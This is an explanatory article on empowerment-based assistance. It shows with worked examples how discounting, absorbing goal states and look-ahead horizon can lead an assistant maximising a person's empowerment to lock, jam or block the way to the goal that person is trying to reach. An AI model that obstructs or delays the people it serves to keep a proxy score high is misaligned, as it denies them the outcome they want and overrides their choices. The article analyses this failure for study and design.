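# Absorbing Goal States, Horizon Length and Discounting in Empowerment-Based Assistance

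## Empowerment, end states and assistants that keep options open

In artificial intelligence and robotics, empowerment is a measure of how much an agent can affect what happens to it next. It is high when the agent can reach many distinct futures and zero when all its actions lead to the same outcome. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and is expressed in bits. Researchers first proposed it as a drive for robots and simulated organisms without a particular task. They later applied it to helping people, since a robot or program that lacks information about a person's goals can still act to keep plenty of options open for that person.

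Empowerment-based assistance has a problem when the person wants to finish something. Completing a task may leave nothing further to do in the small world that the assistant models, and such an end state has zero empowerment. An assistant that tries to keep empowerment high may then treat the person's success as a loss. Whether it does depends on choices that designers often make for mathematical convenience, such as how far ahead to count options and what to assume happens after the task ends.

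### Measuring options in bits

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice. A state describes the system at one moment, in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. At each step the agent picks an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of every possible next state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), a long survey of these models, uses the running example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. The robot's state includes its location and whether mail is waiting, and an attempt to move to the next room might succeed 90% of the time. If every action had exactly one possible result, the world would be deterministic.

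Empowerment rests on mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals on average about another. Write A for the agent's actions, S′ for the state that follows them, and H for entropy, which measures uncertainty: four equally likely outcomes carry 2 bits of it, a certain outcome carries none. Then

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The first term is the uncertainty about where the agent will end up. The second is the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows the agent's actions. The difference is the part of the outcome that the actions control.

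The n-step empowerment of a state s is the largest value that this quantity can take when A is a sequence of n actions starting from s:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here p(A) is a probability distribution over action sequences, and the maximum is taken over all such distributions. This maximum is the channel capacity, the most information that a noisy channel can transmit, with the action sequence as the input and the later state as the output. The look-ahead horizon is n. In most work, the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and does not adjust it along the way.

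Taking the maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions makes a large difference to empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state while the last leads to another. If the agent picks uniformly at random, it nearly always reaches the same state, so its choice carries only about 0.08 bits of information (converted from the paper's natural logarithms). Its empowerment is a full bit, because it could divide its choices evenly between the two outcomes. Empowerment therefore measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it is likely to do. Effective empowerment is the same information computed without the maximum, for the actions a person actually tends to take, and it can be much lower than empowerment.

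In a deterministic world, empowerment depends only on the number of reachable states. Once the actions are known, the outcome is certain, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) is left. That term is largest when all N reachable states are equally likely, where it equals log₂ N.

A person on an open floor of square cells can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. After one step there are 5 possible cells, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Over five steps there are 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences, but they end in only 61 distinct cells, which gives about 5.93 bits. Walls reduce the number of reachable cells. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) reproduces a map of a 10-by-10 maze in which five-step empowerment runs from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from about 11 reachable cells in the most cramped spot to about 46 in the best one.

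Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of reachable states always adds one bit, so going from one option to two adds as much as going from fifty to a hundred. Losing a few options therefore lowers empowerment sharply when few are left but barely changes it when there are many.

Empowerment also depends on what S′ includes. In the original definition, S′ is only what the agent's sensors register. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the agent cannot perceive the box, the empowerment map is flat, as though there were no box. If it can, empowerment is higher near the box, because different paths to the same cell can leave the box in different places. The simplest assumption for assistance, which the exit example below makes, is that the person perceives the whole state.

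### From the agent's own options to a person's

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment at the University of Hertfordshire in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005). They wanted a general alternative to the utility functions that engineers write by hand for each new task. They were inspired by biology, where evolution gives feedback mainly through death. That feedback is slow and sparse, so an animal would benefit from a local signal of which situations are good to be in. Things as different as sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all give their owner more possibilities. The paper also cites the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players noticed the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them.

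The advice that players should seek mobility came with the condition that everything else is equal, and a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), repeats that condition in its title. The condition does not hold for a person with a definite goal. Salge and colleagues warn that an algorithm that maximises empowerment will not seek out the designer's goal state if that state is not highly empowered. Their survey also equates vanishing empowerment with the agent's death. This is sensible for a robot near a cliff, but it fits less well for a person whose empowerment is zero after going home.

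In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) looked for a substitute for Asimov's fictional laws that would not require a robot to understand words such as "harm". In one of their proposals, the robot chooses its actions to maximise the human's empowerment. In a simulated room, a laser beam bars the human's way, and the robot can block the beam without damage. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot moves there without being told where the human is heading. The human's empowerment drops when the robot gets in the human's way. The robot needs a model of how the world responds, and it has to know which actions the human can take and what the human can perceive.

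*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) contrasts its approach with the more common one, in which an assistant guesses the person's goal from their behaviour and then helps with that goal. In its opening illustration, a robot controls several doors. The person is heading for door C, but the robot guesses B and opens the wrong door. A robot guided by empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C. Empowerment here depends on how many distinct places the person can reach, so a second route to the same place adds nothing.

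In the laser room and door examples, keeping the person's options open is the same as helping them, because they have not yet reached their goal.

### End states, episodes and discounting

Boutilier and colleagues define an absorbing state as one that the system never leaves once it enters. In their example, a mail robot is programmed to stay put whenever it is in the office and mail is waiting, which makes that situation absorbing. This definition is a little too loose for empowerment, which measures what an agent could do. The robot stays only because of its program and could still move elsewhere, so its empowerment there would be above zero. From here on, "absorbing state" means a state in which every available action leads back to that same state, which is the stricter case that matters for assistance.

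A terminal state is a scoring convention. When the system reaches one, the episode ends and nothing more is added to the score. Tasks that end this way, such as a game of chess, are called episodic. In continuing tasks, such as those of a thermostat or a household robot that nobody plans to switch off, the score accumulates without end.

The two kinds of end state are easy to confuse because textbooks deliberately model one with the other. In the classical planning problem that Boutilier and colleagues describe, the agent collects its reward on reaching the goal, then enters an absorbing state with no further rewards or costs. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, likewise models termination as a state that persists forever at zero cost. Stopping gives the same total as adding zeros forever, but a designer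 who assigns any other value to the time after the goal changes the problem.

Finishing a task also does not have to lead to an end state of either kind. Jung and colleagues use a standard test problem in which a taxi on a grid delivers a passenger, and the program then puts the taxi back in the centre and supplies a new passenger. Delivery raises empowerment in nearby states because it gives the taxi a way to reach the centre in one step.

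When a score is summed over endless steps, the total can grow without limit, and totals then can't be used to compare two courses of action. The standard remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The present step's score counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. A steady score of 1 bit per step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ) bits, which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

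The same formula also describes a process that has a chance of 1 − γ of ending for good at every step, as when a robot may break down. The chance that it is still running after t steps is γᵗ, which is the weight that discounting gives to step t. So a discounted sum over endless time equals the expected undiscounted sum over a run of uncertain length. Fox even calls it a mistake to regard the discounted setting as having an infinite horizon. The average run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This average serves as a rough horizon, but later steps still count. With γ = 0.9, a step ten moves away has a weight of about 0.35.

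The horizon set by the discount factor γ is separate from the look-ahead horizon n, and an assistant may have both. With n = 5 and γ = 0.99, the assistant measures at each moment how many states the person could reach within five steps, then adds up about a hundred of those measurements.

### Three ways to put the score into an objective

Empowerment gives each state a score but does not specify how an assistant should act on that score. Published work and its obvious variations use empowerment in three forms.

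**Present state only.** The assistant computes the person's empowerment in each state that its possible actions lead to and picks the action with the highest value, averaging when an action has several possible results. Salge and Polani call this the greedy strategy, and Jung and colleagues also use it for agents that maximise their own empowerment. The assistant considers the future only through the n steps of look-ahead. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent near a cliff, which may value the option of jumping but will not jump, because its options at the bottom are poor.

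**Sum over all states visited.** Here the assistant maximises the expected value of

E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states that the person passes through, E is the person's n-step empowerment in each, and γ is the assistant's discount. Time now counts. A state in which the person lingers contributes again at every step, and a modest score that goes on for long can outweigh a high score that ends soon. To compute the sum the assistant also needs some expectation of what the person will actually do, which the present-state form can do without when the assistant's own action settles the next state.

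**Task reward plus weighted empowerment.** Du and colleagues train their assistant on the reward

R(s) = R_original(s) + c · E(s)

and maximise its discounted sum. R_original covers matters unconnected with the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions. The coefficient c, zero or larger, sets how much a bit of empowerment is worth in units of task reward. If R_original is zero everywhere, this is the sum over all states again, up to a constant factor; if c is zero, empowerment drops out. In between, everything hangs on an exchange rate between two quantities with no common unit, which the designer has to choose.

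### The exit example

A very small world is enough to compare these objectives. No paper named above uses it, and the later calculations based on it are new and short enough to check by hand.

A person stands in one of four places. Movement is deterministic, and at each step the person can stay or move to any of the other three. A door leads to a fifth place, the goal. When it is open, the person can reach the goal in one step from any of the four. Every action at the goal keeps the person there, so the goal is an absorbing state in the strict sense.

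The assistant acts once, before the person's first step, by permanently opening or locking the door. Scoring begins immediately afterwards, while the person is still in one of the four places. The assistant knows the layout and, if its objective requires predicting the person's actions, how the person behaves. It gets no separate reward when the person reaches the goal.

The person wants to leave. If the door is open, they go through it at the first step. In a variant, the person leaves with probability p at each step and otherwise stays among the four places, which allows for someone who dawdles or has something to do there first.

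## Why a finished task scores zero and when an assistant blocks it

The goal in the exit example is an absorbing state, and a person who has reached it has zero empowerment. The proof is short and works for any look-ahead horizon n. Call the absorbing state g. The first action taken in g leads back to g, so does the next, and after n actions the person is still in g, whichever actions they chose. The later state S′ is therefore g with certainty, and its entropy H(S′) is zero. Mutual information is never negative and never larger than the entropy of the outcome, which gives

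0 ≤ I(A; S′ | g) ≤ H(S′ | g) = 0

for every probability distribution over action sequences. The maximum over those distributions is then zero as well. In a deterministic world the same result comes from counting: there is one reachable state, and log₂ 1 = 0.

The argument holds for any horizon n, so looking further ahead does not raise the score of a finished task. By contrast, a passenger in a lift whose buttons have stopped working has zero empowerment over the next ten seconds but positive empowerment over ten minutes, because by then they will be out of the lift and able to walk where they like.

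Empowerment cannot be negative, so no state, however poor, can score lower than an absorbing goal's zero. Measures that count goals can also give a score of zero. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) builds individual power from a person's chances of attaining different goals. This power equals log₂ k when the person can surely attain any one of k goals, so it is zero in an end state that satisfies exactly one goal.

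### The three-state example

Jung and colleagues analyze an example with three states, #1, #2 and #3, and two actions, A and D. State #3 is absorbing. In #2, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to #3. In #1, A keeps the agent there 90% of the time and otherwise moves it to #2. The possible results of D in #1 overlap with those of A.

For each state they calculate the mutual information twice, first for an agent that picks every action sequence with equal probability, and then for the distribution over action sequences that maximizes it, which gives the empowerment. They report the exponential of each result, which can be interpreted as the effective number of distinguishable outcomes. A value of 1 means no influence (0 bits), and a value of 2 means one bit.

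| State | Choice of actions | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | equal probability | 1.70 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| #1 | empowerment | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| #2 | equal probability | 2 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| #2 | empowerment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| #3 | either | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

State #3 stays at 1 throughout, and Jung and colleagues conclude that absorbing states are "dead" states.

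From state #2, 31 of the 32 five-step action sequences end in #3, because a single wrong move leads there and there is no way back. An agent that picks among the 32 at random almost always ends up in #3, so its choice carries only about 0.2 bits. The maximum comes from putting half the probability on the one sequence that stays in #2 and half on the rest, which gives the full bit at every horizon.

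State #2 gets its score from two outcomes, staying alive in #2 or moving to the dead state #3, and both count equally even though #3 has zero empowerment. If the transition from #2 to #3 were removed, both actions in #2 would lead back to #2. State #2 would then be absorbing, and its empowerment would fall from one bit to zero.

### Before the goal: predictable behaviour

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), from UC Berkeley and Princeton, introduced the term effective empowerment for the measure without the maximum. The paper studies assistants that learn to increase a person's influence without modeling what the person wants. At each step, effective empowerment is the mutual information between the person's current action and a state a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. The assistant's objective is the discounted sum of these values over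 an infinite horizon.

Each of these terms is zero at an absorbing goal. The formula takes the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the future state given the person's action divided by its probability when the action is unknown. At the goal both probabilities are 1, so the logarithm is 0.

Effective empowerment can also reach zero well before the goal. An action cannot carry more information than the uncertainty about which action is taken, so I(A; S′) ≤ H(A). In the exit example with the door open, the person always goes through it at the first step. Their action has no uncertainty, so their effective empowerment is 0 bits before they move, even though they can still reach five destinations and their empowerment is log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits.

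Less decided people fall in between. If the person leaves with probability p and otherwise picks one of the four places with equal probability, the effective empowerment one step ahead is h(p) + 2(1 − p) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. That gives 2 bits for p = 0.5, about 0.67 bits for p = 0.9 and 0 bits for p = 1.

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove more generally that the information a person's real behaviour generates never exceeds their empowerment, and that a person who pursues a known goal by a fixed rule generates none. They call pursuing a goal and maximising this information "opposite activities", because the information comes from randomness in the person's actions, which a good plan tends to eliminate.

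If an observer does not know which of N equally likely goals a person has, the person's actions still carry information about which one it is, up to log₂ N bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes, in which a person always took the best action for their goal. With the goal unknown, behaviour generated 0.497 bits on average, compared with an empowerment of 0.585 bits. The amount falls to zero once the goal is known. Effective empowerment therefore falls before the person finishes, and how early it falls depends on how early the person's next move can be predicted from the state.

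A low empowerment score need not lead an assistant to obstruct anyone. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a writing assistant, built on a language model, that writes predictable text for the person because such text counts as low in empowerment. It takes the longest completion whose cumulative likelihood stays above a threshold and leaves the next real decision to the person, who can then concentrate on the design of a program instead of boilerplate code. This works because the person still has a decision to make after the predictable text, whereas none remains after an absorbing goal.

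### Death and success get the same score

The proof assumes nothing about the state g except that no action leads out of it. This is true of a robot lying broken at the bottom of a cliff, and also of a person who has gone home, if the model includes nothing past their front door.

A zero score is useful when the absorbing state is death, because it leads an agent to avoid dying. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, built agents with no task and no penalty for dying. Instead of empowerment, these agents maximise entropy, measured as the discounted sum, over all future steps, of the uncertainty in their own choice of action. The designer can also include the uncertainty of the next state. An absorbing state offers a single action forever, so it adds nothing to the sum once the agent arrives. In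 one illustration, an agent can enter a room where many actions are available, but it stays out if the room contains many absorbing states.

The agents in these simulations survive without further instruction. In one simulation, the agent moves through four connected rooms with a food source in a corner of each. It loses a unit of energy at every step and can never act again once it runs out. It wanders widely when its energy is high, but heads for the food with almost no variation when its energy is low. In another, a mouse lures a cat around an obstacle, then eats from the food source the cat has left unguarded. In a third, a cart swings a hinged pole about freely but keeps it from tilting past 36 degrees, which is an absorbing state.

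Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also ran agents that maximise empowerment in the four rooms. Their behaviour was far less varied, and they shuttled between the middle of a room and the food, but they too went to the food when energy ran low. Comparison agents, which received a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 once dead, also learned to avoid danger. Which measure an agent maximises seems to matter less than whether that measure is positive while the agent is alive and zero once it is dead.

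That shape also causes the problem in assistance. If the fifth place in the exit example were a pit, the person could still reach it in one step from any of the other four places when the door is open, and still could not get out. The transition probabilities would not change, so neither would the scores. An assistant that computes only empowerment must therefore treat the pit and the way home alike, and if it protects the person from the pit, it will also keep them from going home. To tell the two cases apart, it needs the person's wishes, a designer's reward, or an assumption about what happens next.

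### Having an exit and using it

An agent that maximises its own empowerment can keep an exit available and never take it, as Salge and Polani's agent near the cliff does. An assistant can keep or remove the exit, but the person decides whether to take it. If the assistant's objective penalises taking the exit, the assistant can only prevent this by removing it.

The exit example puts numbers on this. They are new calculations, made with a look-ahead horizon of one step and an assistant's discount of 0.9. With the door locked the person can reach four places, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With the door open they can reach five, which is 2.32 bits. An assistant that scores only the present state compares 2.32 with 2 and opens the door. The extra 0.32 bits are what the option of finishing is worth to it, whether or not anyone uses the option. (The same assistant would open the door to the pit,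 for the same 0.32 bits.)

An assistant that adds up scores over time compares two streams. If it locks the door, the person stays among the four places for good:

2 + 0.9 · 2 + 0.81 · 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 bits

If the assistant opens the door, the person's empowerment is 2.32 bits at the start. The person leaves at the first step and has zero empowerment from then on, so the total is 2.32 bits. If the assistant locks the door, the person's empowerment is 2 bits at the start and adds up to 18 bits over the remaining steps, for a total of 20 bits. The assistant therefore locks the door, because doing so gives 17.68 more bits.

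The order reverses for a person who never wants to leave. They earn 2.32 bits at every step with the door open, or 23.2 bits in total, compared with 20 bits with it locked. The assistant therefore leaves the door open for this person but locks it for someone who wants to leave.

The 20 bits come from counting the same four places again at every step. If the locked-in person plans ten steps ahead, they can still end up in only four places, so their ten-step empowerment is 2 bits, the same as their one-step empowerment. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues make the general point that the information in a whole path is not the sum of the information in its steps, so empowerment does not break down into a score per step. The designer chooses to add it up, and the total reflects how long the person is around as much as how free they are.

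Switching to effective empowerment makes the problem worse in this example. With the door open, the person's first move is certain, which gives 0 bits. With the door locked, a person who paces evenly among the four places generates 2 bits per step, so even an assistant that scores only the present state now locks the door. If the person stands still and waits, both choices score zero and the assistant is indifferent. The score depends on how a frustrated person happens to behave, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether to let them out.

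### What a task reward must be worth

An obvious fix is to reward the assistant for finishing the task. Du and colleagues add c times the person's empowerment to an ordinary reward, and *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) does something similar for an agent's own empowerment. According to that paper, the combined problem is still an ordinary Markov decision process because the extra term depends only on the state. Standard planning methods therefore apply, but the relative size of the two terms still has to be chosen.

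Suppose the assistant receives a reward r once, when the person arrives at the goal. With the door open, arrival comes one step after the start, so the reward counts as 0.9r. The totals are

open: 2.32c + 0.9r

locked: 20c

and opening wins when 0.9r > 17.68c, that is, when r is larger than about 19.6c. For any discount γ, with E₄ and E₅ for the empowerment with four and five reachable places, the condition is

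r / c > [E₄ / (1 − γ) − E₅] / γ

Equivalently, if completion is worth 1, a bit of empowerment must be worth less than about 0.051. The threshold changes little if the person dawdles. For a person who leaves with probability 0.5 at each step, completion must be worth more than 19.3c.

The threshold is much lower if the assistant collects the reward at every step the person spends at the goal. This can happen unintentionally, because a reward that depends only on the state continues while the person stays there, and the person never leaves an absorbing state. The open total is then 2.32c + 9r, and r needs to exceed only about 1.96c. Each step at the goal has to be worth roughly as much as a step in the locked room, which is worth 2 bits. With γ = 0.99, the per-step threshold is still just under 2c, while the threshold for a single reward rises to about 200c. A designer who tests a one-off reward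 at a low γ and then raises γ can turn an assistant that opens the door into one that locks it.

Control engineering experiments with such mixtures are encouraging, but they involve a different kind of goal. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) tests controllers that must swing up a simulated pendulum and hold it upright. Four planning methods guided by the controller's own empowerment succeeded in 23% to 59% of trials. Adding a sparse task cost to the objective raised this to 78% to 100%, while the task cost alone failed to swing the pendulum up. The two terms favour the same outcome here, because empowerment already draws the controller towards stable, highly controllable states such as the upright position. In the exit example the terms conflict, and the pendulum results don't show which would prevail.

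A more basic problem with rewarding completion is that someone must know that reaching the exit is a success, whereas Du and colleagues' ordinary reward deliberately leaves out the person's goal. Rewarding every absorbing state would avoid that requirement, but the assistant would then also earn its reward when the person falls into the pit.

### The conditions for blocking

Locking the door is the better choice in the exit example because of a combination of features. The assistant adds up scores over the time after completion, the goal cannot be left, the assistant controls access to it, and the person is likely to finish. Changing one feature at a time, with the discount at 0.9 and no task reward, gives these totals in bits:

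| Change to the exit example | Door open | Door locked | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.32 | 20 | locks |
| only the present state counts | 2.32 | 2 | opens |
| the person can go from the goal to any of the four places | 23.2 | 20 | opens |
| the person leaves with probability 0.01 per step | 21.3 | 20 | opens |
| the door has no lock | 2.32 | – | has no choice |

The table omits ending the episode at the goal because stopping there gives the same 2.32 bits as adding zeros forever. Either way, the assistant compares opening the door with keeping the room locked, where empowerment continues to accumulate.

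An assistant can also block a goal that is not strictly absorbing. Suppose the person reaches the goal and chooses to stay there, but k states, including the goal, are within one step. Opening the door is then worth 2.32 + 9 · log₂ k bits. The assistant still locks the door at k = 3 (16.6 bits) but opens it at k = 4 (20.3 bits). An absorbing goal is the extreme case of a goal that leaves the person with fewer options than before.

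Most worthwhile commitments fit that description. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment, and gives the example of a family that has a child and then has far fewer choices about where to go on holiday. The paper's guarantee that effective empowerment serves the person's interests does not cover this case well. It assumes that the person, given unlimited time, can reach any state, but someone in an absorbing state can reach no other. It also assumes that the rewards people might care about are spread evenly over all states. The guarantee is therefore about the average over those rewards, and may not hold for a person who cares about one particular exit.

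An assistant can score higher by delaying the person even when it cannot keep them out. Suppose it can jam the door for only one step, after which the door opens for good. Jamming gives 2 bits for the first step and then 2.32 bits, discounted by 0.9, for a total of 4.09. Opening at once gives 2.32. The assistant would therefore delay again at every opportunity. Test environments commonly allow this kind of physical control. In the block-moving grid that Du and colleagues use, an assistant can push a heavy block onto the square the person is trying to reach, and the person can then only wait beside it. This happened in their experiments with assistants that had guessed the wrong goal.

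"Likely to finish" turns out to be a weak requirement. If the person leaves with probability p at each step, the open door is worth

2.32 / (1 − 0.9(1 − p))

bits, and this drops below 20 once p exceeds about 0.018. A person who would stay for 56 steps on average before leaving is already close enough to the exit, by this measure, for the assistant to lock it. The assistant also doesn't need to know that the person wants to go. If it assumes that they pick at random among the five places they can reach, then p is 0.2, the open door is worth 8.3 bits, and it locks the door all the same.

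## How the look-ahead horizon changes the score of finishing

The look-ahead horizon makes no difference in the exit example. The person can reach every other place in one step, so with the door open their empowerment is log₂ 5 whether the assistant looks one step ahead or a hundred. At the goal, it is zero at every horizon. Most environments are larger, and the horizon determines how much of them the assistant counts. The effect of a longer horizon on the score of a finished task depends on whether the person can leave the goal again.

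### Walking to a corner

A person stands in the centre of a room of 21 by 21 square cells and wants to reach one particular corner, which is 20 steps away. At each step they can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, and a move into a wall leaves them where they are. The world is deterministic, so their n-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells they can reach within n steps. From the centre, these cells form a diamond of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which touches the walls at n = 10. From the corner, they form a triangle of (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 cells, for horizons up to 20.

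The corner is either an ordinary cell, which the person can leave, or an absorbing state. The losses below are new calculations, in bits. Each loss is the person's empowerment in the centre minus their empowerment on reaching the corner.

| Look-ahead horizon | Cells within reach of the centre | Cells within reach of an ordinary corner | Loss at an ordinary corner | Loss at an absorbing corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
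| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 61 | 21 | 1.54 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 221 | 66 | 1.74 | 7.79 |
| 20 | 441 | 231 | 0.93 | 8.78 |
| 40 | 441 | 441 | 0 | 8.78 |

The loss at the ordinary corner comes from the walls, which cut off nearly three quarters of the diamond of cells within reach. The loss peaks at a horizon of ten. Beyond that, each extra step adds fewer new cells at the centre, and the corner catches up. At 40 steps, the distance between opposite corners, the loss is gone. This is sensible, because someone who has walked to an ordinary corner loses only the time it takes to walk back.

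Moving from the centre of the room to an absorbing goal in the corner loses all of the centre's empowerment, because the goal's empowerment is zero at any horizon. If the person can stay put, empowerment never falls as the horizon grows, because any cell they can reach in n steps they can also reach in n + 1. A longer horizon therefore increases the loss until the person can reach every cell in the room within that horizon.

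A designer might lengthen the horizon to stop an assistant from resisting a harmless trip to the corner, but this also increases its resistance to every goal the person cannot leave. At 40 steps, the absorbing corner scores zero and the other 440 cells each score 8.78 bits. The only remaining difference in score is between a finished task and an unfinished one.

The option of finishing also loses value. If the assistant blocks the way to the corner, the person in the centre can reach 440 cells instead of 441 at a horizon of 20 or more. That is a difference of 0.003 bits, compared with 0.32 bits for the open door in the exit example. In a large world with a long horizon, having the exit therefore adds almost nothing to the person's empowerment, while using it reduces their empowerment to zero.

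Most of that loss comes at the last step. With a horizon of ten, the person loses 1.54 bits of empowerment over the 19 steps to the cell beside the absorbing corner, then 6.25 bits on stepping into the corner. Stepping into an ordinary corner reduces empowerment by 0.20 bits. An assistant that compares only the next few states has little reason to interfere during the walk but a strong reason to interfere when the person is about to arrive.

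### Options beyond a narrow passage

At one step, the penalty for the absorbing corner is only 2.32 bits, but a short horizon can also penalise a completion that leaves the person much better off. Salge and colleagues point out that one-step empowerment is the same for an agent locked in a room with walls one step away as for one on an open field, and that something just beyond the horizon can completely change the result.

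The score can be far off. Suppose the corner is now the first cell of a corridor ten cells long and one cell wide, and the person cannot return to the room after entering the corridor. The far end opens through the middle of a wall into a hall of 100 by 100 cells. Finishing the task then moves the person from a room of 441 cells to a region of 10,010 cells.

From the corner, the person can reach 2 cells within one step, 6 within five and 11 within ten, and only the last of those 11 is in the hall. The corresponding losses from finishing are 1.32, 3.35 and 4.33 bits. At ten steps, the assistant therefore rates this completion far below a trip to an ordinary corner, and the loss is more than half of what it would be if the corner were a dead end. The loss is still 1.75 bits at 20 steps, and the scores are equal at 30. At 40 steps, the person can reach 971 cells from the corner and 571 from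 the centre, where the 571 includes cells reached by way of the corner, so finishing counts as a gain of 0.77 bits.

The horizon needed here depends on the length of the corridor and on how much lies beyond it. A designer who knows both has little need for the score to judge that the hall is worth having. If the assistant's model stops at the corner, no horizon is long enough, because the corridor is an absorbing state in that model.

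Long horizons take more computation, which pushes designers towards short ones. Jung and colleagues say that empowerment usually needs a look-ahead of more than one step to be meaningful, but their method lists every possible action sequence, and the number of sequences is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps. Five actions give about 9.8 million sequences at ten steps and about 9 × 10²⁷ at forty. In a deterministic grid, one can count the reachable cells instead, but this shortcut doesn't work in a noisy world. If the simulation advances in steps of 0.01, a look-ahead of one time unit takes a hundred actions.

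Jung and colleagues found that short horizons were enough for the control problems they studied, evidently because small local differences in empowerment led their agents to the states the designers intended. In the corridor, the local differences lead away from the intended state, so this result gives little reason to expect short horizons to be enough for assistance.

### Objections to any fixed horizon

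Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, compare empowerment with their own measure, POWER, which is the normalised average, over many reward functions, of the best value attainable from a state. They object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and ignores the rate at which the agent discounts the future. The grid supports the first objection. Nothing about the walk to the corner gives a reason to choose a horizon of 10 over one of 40, yet ending in the ordinary corner lowers empowerment by 1.74 bits at a horizon of 10 and not at all at 40.

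Letting the horizon n grow without bound does not always remove the need to choose one, because empowerment may have no limit. Turner and colleagues draw a small world in which its value depends on whether n is even or odd. The same happens in a world with three places, A, B and C. A person at A has to move at every step, to either B or C, and from either one they can only return to A. Empowerment at A is therefore 1 bit when n is odd, because the person can choose whether to end at B or C, and 0 bits when n is even, because they always end at A.

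At every even horizon, A therefore scores the same as an absorbing state, although the person there has a real choice on every other move. Adding a "stay" action fixes this, because the set of reachable states then never shrinks as the horizon lengthens. The grid and the exit example both have a "stay" action, but many models do not, such as chess, where a player may not pass.

The remaining objection concerns the path to the final state. Turner and colleagues show two states with equal empowerment at every horizon n, although one gives the agent more control over its path. In a version of their case with absorbing goals, which the person cannot leave, the person chooses between a left door and a right door to reach a red room or a blue room. In one building, the left door leads only to the red room and the right door only to the blue room. In the other, each door leads to both rooms. In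 either building, the person can be in one of two states after any given number of steps, so their empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. Yet only the second building lets the person go through the left door and end up in the blue room. If passing through a particular door and reaching a particular room each carried a reward, the person could always collect both rewards in the second building, but in the first only if that door led to that room.

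Changing the horizon doesn't help with this, because empowerment at any horizon counts only the states reachable at a single moment and ignores how states at different moments are connected. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be adjusted, perhaps by measuring the information actions carry about whole sequences of states, but they consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the comparison.

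For someone building an assistant, the arbitrary choice of horizon is a serious problem when the person can leave the goal, since the horizon alone can create or remove a penalty for finishing. The choice matters less than it seems to when the goal is absorbing, because finishing is penalized at every horizon and only the size of the penalty changes.

### Adding up many horizons

Once the horizon n is long enough for the person to get from any place to any other, every state has the same score. Salge and colleagues give the example of the 10-by-10 maze, where an agent can reach every square from every other in 100 steps, so empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. They note that scores also become equal if the agent's sensors are so fine that each action sequence produces its own reading, because every state then scores the logarithm of the number of sequences. They described how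 to choose a horizon and a resolution between these extremes as "a current research question".

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, propose not to choose. They add up the empowerment for many horizons and give longer ones less weight:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + … + λᴴE_{H+1}(s)

Here Eₙ is the ordinary n-step empowerment and H is the value of n at which the sum stops. The look-ahead discount λ, between 0 and 1, applies within the score of a single state. Schneider and colleagues note that it serves a different purpose from the discount γ.

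The experiments use an agent's own empowerment as a form of practice. An agent on a grid, with four moves and a "wait" action, first learns to seek out cells with high empowerment. It then receives a reward for reaching a particular goal cell, and the measure of success is how quickly it learns this task. Episodes last 32 steps. The map of 32-step empowerment on this grid is mostly uniform, as expected from the argument about long horizons.

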